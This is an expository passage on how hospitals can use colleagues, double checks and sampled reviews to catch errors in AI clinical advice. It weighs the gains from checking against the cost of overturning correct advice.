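Loafing can cancel most of the benefit of a second person. Suppose someone working alone catches 80% of failures. Two such people working independently would catch 96% between them. If each catches a quarter fewer because the other is there, each catches 60% and the pair catches 84%, barely more than one person alone.

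Cymek also found that participants who shared the task but expected individual feedback afterwards monitored about as well as people working alone, and the pairs then had an advantage over individuals. A hospital could copy this by telling each nurse privately which errors they caught and which they missed in a simulation.

Telling staff they are accountable seems to do less. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried to make pilots feel accountable for their performance in a flight simulator, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But the researchers noticed this only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable. The result gives little support to regulators who rely on accountability to make nurses verify AI output.

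A reliable partner can make loafing worse. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) summarises a study in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first person made almost no mistakes, the second checked less and less often, and missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone.

In the paper's own experiment, a robot arm took the first person's place. Forty-two students searched pictures of circuit boards for defects, either alone or after the robot had marked the defects it found. The robot marked the first 72 defects correctly and later missed five. On average, students who worked after the robot found 3.3 of those five, while those working alone found 4.2. Both groups uncovered nearly all of each board and took their time, so the students with the robot seem to have looked at the right places with less attention. Similarly, the students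 in the prescribing experiment described earlier opened the right page of the drug reference but missed the warning on it.

The robot's record of 72 correct marks could have lowered the students' attention even if nobody had called it a teammate, so the experiment doesn't separate loafing from complacency. On a ward, both could make a nurse less careful when checking a dose that a reliable AI has calculated and a trusted colleague has approved.

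### The medication double check

Nurses have long used second checks when giving medicines. In a double check, two nurses verify details such as the patient, the drug and the dose before one of them gives the medicine. The check is independent if the second nurse works without hearing the first nurse's result, and primed if the first nurse shares information that suggests what the second should find.

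The child in the earlier example needed 150 mg of paracetamol. A nurse who says "This is 150 mg, can you check it?" has primed the colleague, who only has to confirm the figure. In an independent check, the colleague would read the order, look up the child's weight, calculate the dose and then measure what is in the syringe. If an AI calculated the 150 mg, reading its answer aloud primes the colleague in the same way.

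Hospitals that require independent checks may get primed ones instead. Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, summarises an observational study by her team in a children's hospital. Observers followed 298 nurses as they gave more than 5,100 doses. The hospital required an independent double check for 3,563 of these doses and had a step-by-step policy for doing it. Nurses did 36 of these checks (1%) independently and 3,296 (93%) with priming. They skipped or did not complete the rest.

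The researchers found about 72 errors per 100 doses that nurses had double-checked and 71 per 100 that they had not. The rates are high because the researchers counted any departure from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), which is compatible with a moderate benefit, no effect or some harm. Only 36 of the checks were independent, too few to test whether independence helps.

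Checks that nurses chose to make looked more useful. The hospital did not require a second nurse for 1,577 doses, but nurses asked for one for 416 of them. They made 29 errors per 100 doses with this voluntary check and 37 without it, and the odds of an error were 29% lower after adjustment (interval 5% to 46%). Nearly all of these checks were primed too. Nurses may have asked when a particular dose worried them, so the colleague knew what to look for. But they also asked more often when they were not multitasking, and calmer conditions could explain part of the difference despite the adjustment.

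Voluntary checks can miss AI errors because a nurse who believes the AI's answer has no reason to ask a colleague about it. A hospital could therefore keep a short list of AI-assisted decisions that a colleague must always check, and let the nurse decide whether to ask for a check on the others.

Other research on double checks is thin. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) reviewed 13 studies, three of them of good quality. One of those three linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines after a double check and 2.98 after a single one. The difference is about one error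 per 1,160 medicines, and the researchers themselves doubted that it mattered clinically.

Nurses often have practical reasons for skipping or weakening a check. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies, lists interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms, the lack of a second nurse and the belief that the risk is low. It also cites evidence that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior's work. A junior nurse asked to confirm a conclusion reached by both the AI and a senior colleague would need some courage to disagree.

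Simulations suggest that double checks can be superficial even when they are done. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, an exercise for nurses, healthcare assistants and physicians, participants performed a median of one of the seven items in a double check, most commonly the dose, which 48% checked. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could have caught at the double check, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of them, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and did not recognise the mistake.

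### What happens when the check really is independent

Westbrook's team later tested independent checks in a randomised simulation. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals gave medicines with planted errors, working alone for some and using independent double checks for others. The table shows the share of errors they detected.

| Nurses | Checking alone | Independent double check |
|---|---|---|
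| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% |

After adjustment, independent double checks caught 11% more errors overall (interval 1% to 21%). If two nurses each caught 66.3% of errors and their misses were statistically independent, together they would catch about 89%. The actual gain was about half of what that independence would give. Some planted errors were probably hard for everyone, and loafing reduced the gain further. Westbrook reports that nurses were 10% less likely to spot a planted error in a pair than alone. Pairs still caught more because the second nurse found some of the errors the first had missed.

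The benefit went to experienced nurses. For less experienced nurses, the apparent decline from 73% to 67% could be due to chance, but they detected 26% more errors when checking alone than as the first checker in a pair. They may have expected the second nurse to catch whatever they missed. If so, a hospital that wants to protect new staff from AI errors should be careful about promising them a second check.

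Westbrook wants hospitals to stop requiring double checks and let nurses decide when they need one. She cites a children's intensive care unit in the United States that dropped mandatory checks for high-risk drugs. Over 40 months and 4,417 children, researchers saw no increase in errors, length of stay or deaths. A comparison of that size could still miss a small increase in rare, fatal errors. The ISRCTN registry of clinical studies lists a feasibility study on replacing routine double checks with safe single checks. This study should prepare for a full randomised trial.

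Her case against primed checks is persuasive, because they take a second nurse's time without a proven benefit. Her case against independent checks is weaker, because her own trial found that they help overall, although the nurses in it overwhelmingly said they were not feasible on busy wards. The errors planted in the trial were also in medication tasks, so it is only indirect evidence of how well a colleague would catch an AI's wrong diagnosis, which often can't be compared with a written order.

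### Pooling separate judgements

For a diagnosis, a doctor can ask several colleagues for their own opinions and combine them. Suppose a case has two possible answers and three colleagues each have a 75% chance of being right, independently of one another. The majority will be right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has a probability of

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.84.

If three colleagues are each right in 75% of cases and make their errors independently, their majority vote is right in 84%. Real colleagues share training and find the same cases hard, so the actual gain would be smaller.

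The same formula shows that a majority vote can be less accurate than one person's judgement if colleagues have all seen a wrong answer from the AI first. In the mammography experiment described earlier, very experienced radiologists rated about 45% of mammograms correctly after a wrong suggestion. By the formula, the majority of three such radiologists would be right 43% of the time. For the inexperienced radiologists, who were right about 20% of the time, the majority would be right 10% of the time. Voting strengthens whatever most people already lean towards, so colleagues should give their opinions before they see the AI's.

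More opinions do not always help. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested the effect of advice from one, three or five AI advisers on people's predictions. People predicting incomes were right 73.7% of the time with three advisers and 70.6% with one, while five advisers were not significantly better than one. When people predicted whether offenders would reoffend, the number of advisers made no significant difference. Unlike a panel of AI advisers giving short answers, a colleague can examine the patient or ask what the first doctor has left out, but the study still gives some reason to stop at two or three opinions.

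Groups that talk while they use an algorithm may do better than the silent pairs in the control-room experiment. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, suggests that team decisions may have contributed to the success of the algorithm it tested. The study could not compare teams with individuals directly, but it cites earlier research in which groups using AI tended to make better and fairer decisions than individuals. Members of a team can know different facts about a family or a patient, while two people watching the same dials have the same facts and often nothing to discuss. A team member who disagrees with the algorithm also has to explain why.

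A mixed group is attractive for hard clinical cases because a nurse who has watched the patient all night, a pharmacist and a doctor are less likely to make the same mistake than three doctors who have read the same summary. Zöller and colleagues found a similar benefit from adding a physician to a group of LLMs.

### A colleague's opinion beside the AI's advice

Clinicians often have the AI's answer on the screen when they ask a colleague. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) studied this arrangement in three experiments, the third with 336 online workers who judged the tone of short texts with an AI's help. In the first two, a second opinion shown beside the AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance, as people accepted fewer wrong recommendations, but it increased under-reliance, as they also accepted fewer right ones. The second opinion also made the task take longer.

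In the third experiment, participants could request a second opinion. Those who did so at least once relied less on the AI's wrong advice than similar participants without that option, and they did not reject its correct advice more often. This held only when the second opinion agreed with the AI relatively often. The researchers did not randomly assign people to ask, so those who asked may have been more careful to begin with.

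The condition probably holds because a disagreement is more informative when it is rare. Suppose an AI is wrong about 10 of 100 patients. One colleague disagrees with it about 12 patients, including 8 of the 10 it got wrong, so the AI is wrong in two-thirds of the cases where this colleague objects. Another colleague disagrees about 35 patients, including the same 8. The AI is wrong in less than a quarter of those cases, and a nurse who always followed this second colleague would give up 27 right answers to correct 8 wrong ones.

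A nurse seldom has such figures for a colleague. When a colleague and the AI disagree, identifying and checking the fact that would settle the matter is therefore safer than deciding which to trust.

### Asking before showing the AI's answer

A colleague's opinion is most useful as a check if the nurse or doctor presents the patient and hears the colleague's view and reasons before revealing what the AI proposed.

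Imagine a man with diabetes who is drowsy and sweating on the evening after an operation. An AI tool suggests that his morphine is the likely cause, and the nurse finds this convincing. The nurse could ask a colleague, "The system thinks it's the morphine. Does that sound right?" The colleague would probably agree, since morphine often makes patients drowsy.

If the nurse doesn't mention the AI's suggestion at first, the conversation might go differently. The nurse says that the man is drowsy and sweating, breathes 14 times a minute, had morphine two hours ago, took his usual insulin and ate almost nothing at supper. The colleague asks for his blood sugar. Nobody has measured it since noon. The nurse measures it, finds it dangerously low and starts the ward's treatment for low blood sugar while the colleague calls the doctor. Once the patient is safe, the nurse tells the colleague what the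 AI suggested, and they see that the tool had no record of the missed meal.

The nurse in this example mentioned the supper, but a nurse whom the AI has already convinced may describe the morphine in detail and forget the meal. That may mislead a colleague who never hears the AI's answer. A colleague who sees the patient or reads the original chart depends less on which facts the nurse chooses to report. The nurse's question should also be neutral, because "What do you think is going on?" leaves more room for a new idea than "Could this be the morphine?"

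Revealing the AI's answer at the end is still useful because the AI may have picked up something that both nurses missed, such as an interaction between two of the man's drugs. If all three agree, the nurse can be somewhat more confident, though a wrong entry in the record could have misled everyone. If they disagree, the nurses have a question to investigate before anyone acts.

Asking for a colleague's opinion before sharing the AI's result doesn't suit every situation. If the AI reports a dangerous potassium level, the nurse should tell the colleague at once, because an independent opinion isn't worth the delay. On a ward where the AI's risk score appears beside every patient's name, most colleagues will already have seen it. The nurse could then ask someone from another ward, or ask the colleague to examine the patient before they discuss the score.

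### What a team can learn afterwards

A discussion held a week later is too late to help the patient, but it can bring together cases that different people have seen. In a case conference, clinicians discuss one or a few patients in depth. An incident review is a search for the causes of harm or a near miss, and an ordinary team meeting can include a few minutes on how staff have been using AI. Each can show whether one person made a mistake or the AI has a recurring fault.

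Suppose a hospital's sepsis score missed eight of 20 patients with sepsis over three months. Eight different nurses each saw one miss and thought little of it. When the team compared all 20 cases at a meeting, they found a pattern that no nurse could have noticed from a single miss. The score had missed four of the five patients taking steroids, which can suppress fever, but only four of the other 15.

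The team should not be certain yet. If the score really missed 30% of patients whether or not they took steroids, it would miss at least four out of five about 3% of the time. This is weaker evidence of a fault than it looks, because the team might also have sorted the patients by age, sex, shift or type of surgery. If it tried ten such groupings, at least one would look this striking by chance about a quarter of the time. The next step is to check whether the score also missed earlier patients on steroids. Meanwhile, warning nurses takes little effort.

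When choosing cases, the team has to start from patients who deteriorated and then look at what the score showed beforehand. If it reviews only alerts, it will miss the patients the software did not flag. It also needs some patients who did well, because a rule such as "the score is too low in steroid patients" is of little use if the same low scores were right in 50 others. Incident reports can't replace this selection, since they leave out the errors that nobody noticed.

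Discussion also relies on memory, which can be wrong. When the pilots studied by Mosier and colleagues explained their decisions afterwards, they sometimes "remembered" cues that had not been there, apparently filling in what they had expected. A nurse who followed a low risk score may likewise remember the patient looking well even if the patient did not. The team therefore needs a saved record of the case as much as a supervisor does.

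Discussion can also go wrong if a respected consultant opens the meeting with an explanation, because juniors may then keep a better one to themselves. The chair can instead start by handing out the facts of the case without the AI's advice and asking everyone to write down what they would have done. Comparing these answers with the AI's advice shows how many people would have caught the error unaided. If nine out of ten would have caught it, the team should ask why the AI persuaded the clinician. If only two would have, the hospital may need a new test or a specialist's opinion for such cases, because asking another colleague would rarely have helped.

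A meeting can also reveal gradual changes in habits. Khumalo and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 18 professionals in cancer care and one AI developer for *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, and heard about over-reliance on AI and less critical review of its results. People may notice such a change in the team before they notice it in themselves. A chair could ask, "What did we check a year ago that we no longer check?" The answer might be that nobody opens the original scan once the AI has labelled it normal, a change that would not appear in any single incident report.

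When a ward finds a fault, someone also has to report it to the hospital's software team or the developer, or it will continue to affect other wards. The simplest arrangement is to name one person at each meeting to report the problem and bring the reply to the next meeting.

### Colleagues who keep quiet about AI

These checks depend on clinicians being willing to say that they used AI. Like trainees, qualified staff may worry about their reputation, and a doctor whose standing rests on diagnostic ability has more to lose by admitting to using AI for a diagnosis than for shortening a letter. The worry probably also depends on the tool. The cancer professionals whom Khumalo and Alaqra interviewed did not regard accountability as a significant obstacle to AI that reads images. Clinicians may find it easier to talk about a tool that the hospital bought and everyone uses than about a chatbot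 on their own phone.

A second opinion is less independent than it seems when a colleague gets it from the same AI and doesn't say so. Suppose a doctor asks a colleague about a rash and deliberately leaves out the chatbot's answer. The colleague, unsure, steps away, puts the same description into the same chatbot and returns with its diagnosis. The doctor now believes a person and an AI have independently agreed. To prevent this, the doctor can ask what the colleague based the opinion on. The colleague can say "I looked it up with AI" without embarrassment if that is a normal answer in the department.

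Failing to disclose AI use also distorts what a team learns from its mistakes. If six doctors follow the same wrong advice from a chatbot and only two say so, a review will find two errors linked to AI and four that look like personal lapses. Those four doctors may receive extra training they don't need, while the chatbot keeps giving the same advice.

The wish for openness conflicts to some extent with the remedy for social loafing. People in Cymek's experiments checked more carefully when they expected individual feedback, but staff who expect individual criticism have a reason to hide their use of AI. Hospitals can avoid much of this conflict by giving individual feedback on simulated cases, where nobody has harmed a patient, and using real cases to look for faults in the tool and in how the ward works. Managers still have to deal with recklessness when they find it. When a doctor reports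 having believed a plausible wrong answer, those at the meeting should first ask how many others would have believed it.

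## How much checking is worth its cost

A colleague's second opinion or an outdated guideline can lead a nurse to reject correct AI advice. This matters little when the AI is often wrong, because the second source prevents far more errors than it causes. But if the AI is right more often than whoever checks it, extra checks can cause more wrong decisions than they prevent. They also take staff away from patients.

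### The case for leaving the AI alone

The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors made this objection in JAMA in August 2026. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* predicts that AI alone will outdo physicians who use AI at taking histories, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) quotes their view that a human who corrects the AI is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". Two of the four have a financial interest. Neal Khosla runs an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

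In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, replies that physicians have to stay in the loop, and asks who would want an LLM to treat their chest pain. His question is about what patients will accept, and the answer wouldn't show which arrangement makes fewer mistakes.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reported an early result in favour of the objection. Physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points above the group with conventional resources (95% confidence interval 2 to 30). The interval is wide because the model answered only six cases, three times each. The researchers refined the prompt for these runs, whereas physicians using GPT-4 wrote their own, so better prompting may explain some of the gap.

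The pattern extends beyond medicine. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations on average. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. A hospital whose staff work without AI would therefore probably gain from giving it to them, even if the AI alone would do better.

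A large comparison supports the same conclusion. *RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that combines several LLMs to recognise and manage rare diseases. Twenty-three physicians from ten hospitals assessed 1,287 past cases, 371 of them rare diseases, with and without the system's help. The researchers counted a rare case as a success only if screening, diagnosis, treatment and prognosis were all correct.

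| | Rare diseases flagged at screening | Every stage right |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 36.9% | 0.8% |
| Physicians with RareLens | 56.9% | 10.0% |
| RareLens alone | 78.4% | 21.3% |

With the AI system's help, physicians corrected 49.8% of their wrong screening answers and changed 7.3% of their right answers to wrong ones. They still performed worse than the system, mainly because they left the other half of their errors uncorrected. Anchoring may have contributed, since they committed to an answer before seeing the system's output. Rare diseases are also an extreme case because a physician may never have seen the condition before, and the developers tested their own system on written records.

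### What it costs to reject correct advice

The study of 46 dermatology physicians described earlier, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both kinds of mistake. Its published counts also show how physicians would have done if they had accepted every answer from CORA, the system they used.

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong |
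|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 577 | 67 |
| Wrong | 92 | 31 | 61 |

Accepting every answer from CORA would have given 87.5% accuracy, compared with the physicians' 82.6%. By using their own judgement, the physicians avoided 31 of CORA's errors but got 67 decisions wrong that CORA had right. Under-reliance therefore caused more errors in this study than over-reliance, although it attracts fewer warnings. This result applies only to physicians checking answers with their unaided judgement, not to checks against outside sources.

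Efforts to reduce one of these mistakes can increase the other. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with an AI that was right 75% of the time, participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. Some saw only the overall advice, while others also saw explanations and separate advice for each type of data. The additions made people more trusting but no better at telling good advice from bad. The share of correct advice that people followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, but the share of wrong advice that they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%.

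A smaller study had more encouraging results, but they provide little evidence of how often clinicians reject good advice at work. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians ranked the answers of three AI models to 315 cases, and only the answer ranked first counted as "trusted". Physicians trusted 23.9% of the wrong answers from a model that could search guidelines and use calculators, and distrusted only 4.6% of its right ones. They distrusted 52.9% of the right answers from the same model without those tools. However, only one answer per case could come first, so a right answer ranked second behind another right answer counted as distrusted. The physicians also made no decisions of their own.

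### A rule for when to check

Let *p* be the AI's error rate, *c* the chance that a check corrects an error, *q* the chance that it overturns correct advice, and *H* the harm of a wrong decision. A check is worthwhile when

*p* × *c* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *q* × *H* + the cost of the check.

The left side is the harm that the check prevents. The right side is the harm it adds, plus the value of the time it takes, which must be in the same units as *H*. That value could be the harm to other patients who wait while a nurse checks.

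Suppose a source is right about 80% of the AI's errors and the clinician sides with it in 70% of those cases. The earlier formula for surviving errors then gives a *c* of 0.56. Suppose also that the source contradicts 5% of the AI's correct advice and the clinician follows the source in 30% of those cases, so *q* is 0.015.

No study here separately timed the checking of AI advice, but several allow a rough estimate. RheumNow reports a trial in which doctors using their own resources took an average of 206 seconds to diagnose a written rheumatology case. In the experiment with CORA, 16 questions took an estimated 20 to 30 minutes, including reading the cited passages, or about one and a half minutes each. The table uses 206 seconds per check.

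| AI error rate | Errors removed per 100 checks | Errors added | Net errors prevented | Staff time per error prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 | 1.35 | 4.25 | 1.3 hours |
| 5% | 2.8 | 1.43 | 1.38 | 4.2 hours |
| 3% | 1.68 | 1.46 | 0.23 | 25 hours |
| 1% | 0.56 | 1.49 | −0.93 | None prevented |

Leaving aside the time it takes, the check causes as many errors as it prevents when the AI is wrong in about 2.6% of cases. Just above that rate, it prevents more errors than it causes, but each error prevented takes more time than most wards could spare. The time per error prevented rises steeply as the AI's error rate falls towards 2.6%, because there are fewer errors to catch while nearly every check still risks replacing good advice with bad.

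By the same rule, the physicians who used CORA were a poor check on it. They corrected about 34% of its errors and overturned about 10% of its right answers. At those rates, their changes would have done more good than harm only if CORA had been wrong more than 24% of the time, but it was wrong 12.5% of the time.

A hospital can also lower the break-even error rate by lowering *q*. If a nurse responds to a disagreement by repeating a measurement or calling the pharmacist, instead of dropping the AI's advice, she will discard fewer right answers. Cutting *q* from 0.015 to 0.005 would lower the break-even error rate from 2.6% to 0.9%. The extra step takes time only in the few cases where the sources disagree.

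### Patients hidden in the average

An overall error rate is a poor guide if the errors cluster. Suppose an AI is wrong about 20 of 1,000 patients, or 2%, and that 10 or 11 of those errors are among the 50 patients who take steroids. With the invented values above, checking all 1,000 patients would take 57 hours and add about 3.5 more errors than it removed, while checking only the 50 would take less than three hours and prevent about 5 errors.

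In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) found this kind of clustering in a system that recommends fluids and drugs to support blood pressure. They estimated how 6,928 past patients would have fared under its recommendations, using a score based on survival and changes in severity. Overall, the system did better than the doctors who had treated the patients. Its advantage was significantly smaller, and may have disappeared, where reasonable treatments varied widely or several organs showed abnormal values, but severity alone made no such difference.

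The researchers then gave six of these complex cases to 228 US critical care physicians. Those who saw a single AI recommendation chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions, clearly better than the 31.8% they would have reached by always following it. Physicians without AI chose an optimal treatment in 47.1% of decisions, a difference from the AI group that could be due to chance. When the recommendation was poor, physicians who saw it often chose a similar but better treatment, such as a slightly different amount of fluid.

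This is strong evidence against removing specialists from hard cases, and it fits the rule. The AI's recommendation was wrong about two-thirds of the time in these cases, so there was much to correct. But the physicians did not always resist bad advice. They adopted the AI's exact plan more often than physicians without AI would have chosen it, and this increase was not significantly smaller when the plan was poor.

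Accuracy can also fall when an AI moves to a new hospital. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, cite a review in which most radiology algorithms did at least somewhat worse on outside data. They also describe software trained on patients of mixed ages that failed on children's wrists, where the growth plates change how the bones look. They suggest a second program that warns staff when a patient differs greatly from those in the training data. A ward could use these warnings to decide which patients' AI results to check.

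Toma and Yusupov also argue that statistics from a population cannot provide certainty about one patient. That is true, but guidelines and a doctor's experience have the same limitation. This limitation is a reason to examine the patient, but it does not by itself justify preferring the doctor's judgement to the AI's.

### Unequal harms

The rule assumes that every wrong decision does the same harm. Suppose an AI advises sending home a man with chest pain. He may die if the advice is wrong, whereas if a check overturns correct advice, he spends an unnecessary night in hospital. If the first mistake is 20 times as harmful as the second, the break-even error rate falls from 2.6% to about 0.13%, so even very accurate advice is worth checking.

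The opposite applies when the AI raises an alarm. If wrongly dismissing an alarm does 20 times as much harm as wrongly acting on it, a check that might cancel the alarm is worthwhile only if more than about 35% of alarms are false. Such a check is clearly worthwhile for the Epic Sepsis Model, because 88% of its alerts are false. When an alarm is nearly always right, the nurse should begin the urgent response and check while it is under way.

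Accuracy scores can miss some harms, such as unnecessary testing. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) cites earlier work in which LLMs recommended more tests and referrals than treating physicians did, at higher projected cost. A plan can follow every guideline and still include scans that will not change a frail patient's treatment. A clinician who removes those scans may score lower in an experiment even though the change helps the patient.

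### Written cases and changing models

Most of the evidence for AI working alone comes from written or simulated cases. Goh and colleagues point out that clinicians had already selected and summarised the facts in the trial's cases, and that the trial did not test whether a model can interview a patient or notice what is missing. They warn against using the result to justify diagnosis by AI without a physician. Some comparisons also put physicians at a disadvantage, such as one cited in Emanuel's essay in which they worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

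Written cases can also disadvantage the AI. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports the essay's point that many studies used models without instructions suited to the task, and that newer models have replaced most of those tested. Newer models may well have lower error rates, which would strengthen the case for fewer checks. But a hospital can't learn its own *p* from a test that favors or disadvantages the AI, so it has to compare the AI's advice with what turned out to be true for its own patients.

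The AI also has to stay accurate. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the models underlying their system could make it less accurate over time. If nobody checks its decisions, patients may be harmed before anyone notices. But a reviewer can detect such a change without checking every decision. Suppose a reviewer examines 100 randomly chosen decisions a month and raises a concern if five or more are wrong. If the AI's error rate rose from 2% to 6%, the reviewer would have about a 72% chance of raising a concern in the first month and about a 92% chance of doing so within two months. If the rate stayed at 2%, the reviewer would raise a false alarm in about one month in 20. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every error, so a real review would take somewhat longer to detect the change.

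### Trust, scrutiny or collaboration

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who questioned whether the Pakistani trial proved automation bias, propose that clinicians trust an AI, scrutinise it or collaborate with it, depending on its measured performance. This is a better starting point than a general instruction to be careful because it lets a hospital check some tools less.

A hospital could put the proposal into practice by adding a third test to the local comparison that Amoei and colleagues suggest, to measure how staff perform when using the AI. If the AI makes few errors and staff who override it are usually wrong, they can mostly trust it while a reviewer checks a sample. If it does worse than the staff, or nobody has measured it, its advice needs to be checked every time. If the AI and the staff are wrong about different patients, it makes sense for them to work together, with staff recording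 their own judgement first and investigating any disagreement.

A single tool may need more than one of these approaches. In the sepsis study, the AI's average performance would have suggested trust, but its performance in complex cases called for scrutiny. The right approach also depends on who is using the tool. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI* describes nine primary care physicians whose plans for specialist cases followed guidelines on 30.2% of points without AI and 60.4% with it. In such cases, a primary care physician's own judgement is a weak check, so the second source should usually be the specialist guideline or a specialist.

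But few hospitals have these measurements. Until they do, it is more practical to decide what to check by how much harm a mistake could cause than by the vendor's error rate.

### Choosing checks and paying for the time

A ward can check some AI-assisted decisions against a second source every time and review a random sample of the rest. It should always check decisions where a mistake could kill or permanently injure someone, decisions about patients for whom the tool is known to perform badly, and any decision where the nurse's own assessment is more worrying than the AI's. It should also check all advice from a new or recently updated tool until the hospital has measured the tool's performance.

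| Decision | Second source | How often | Whose time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose of a high-risk drug | Drug label, then pharmacist | Always | Nurse and pharmacist |
| Sending home a patient with chest pain | Senior doctor who takes the history again | Always | Senior doctor |
| Low risk score, but the nurse is worried | Repeat measurements, then the doctor on call | Always | Nurse and doctor on call |
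| Low risk score in a patient group the tool often misses | Examination at the bedside | Always | Nurse on shift |
| Routine wound care advice from a well-measured tool | Specialist nurse who has not seen the advice | Random sample | Named reviewer |

Sampling can limit how often AI output is checked against a second source, but it does not replace a professional duty. A nurse in Ontario must still verify every AI-written note, whether or not a reviewer later looks at it.

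Suppose a ward makes 520 AI-assisted decisions a week, 20 of which need a check every time. At 206 seconds each, checking all 520 would take about 30 hours a week. Checking the 20 and a 5% sample of the other 500 would take about 2.6 hours, and the sample would supply roughly the 100 reviews a month in the earlier example. If a colleague has to stop work to help, the hospital should count both people's time. It should also allow for interruptions, which a timed experiment with written cases leaves out.

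Better decisions can take longer even with AI help. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a trial that randomised 92 physicians to plan treatment for five written cases with or without GPT-4. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher but took about two minutes longer per case. Goh and colleagues found no clear difference in time for diagnosis. A manager who buys an AI tool to save time and cuts staff in advance may leave clinicians without the extra minutes they need to use it safely.

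Whoever reviews the sample needs regular paid hours, because nobody on a busy shift will give up time with patients to examine decisions that seem to have gone well. Half a day a week would cover the 25 reviews in the example and leave time to report problems to the software team. Pharmacists and senior doctors need scheduled time for the mandatory checks, including at night, when a ward may have to rely on whoever is on call. The hospital can include the checks done by nurses on shift when it calculates how many nurses a ward needs. It might recover some of the time by dropping primed double checks.
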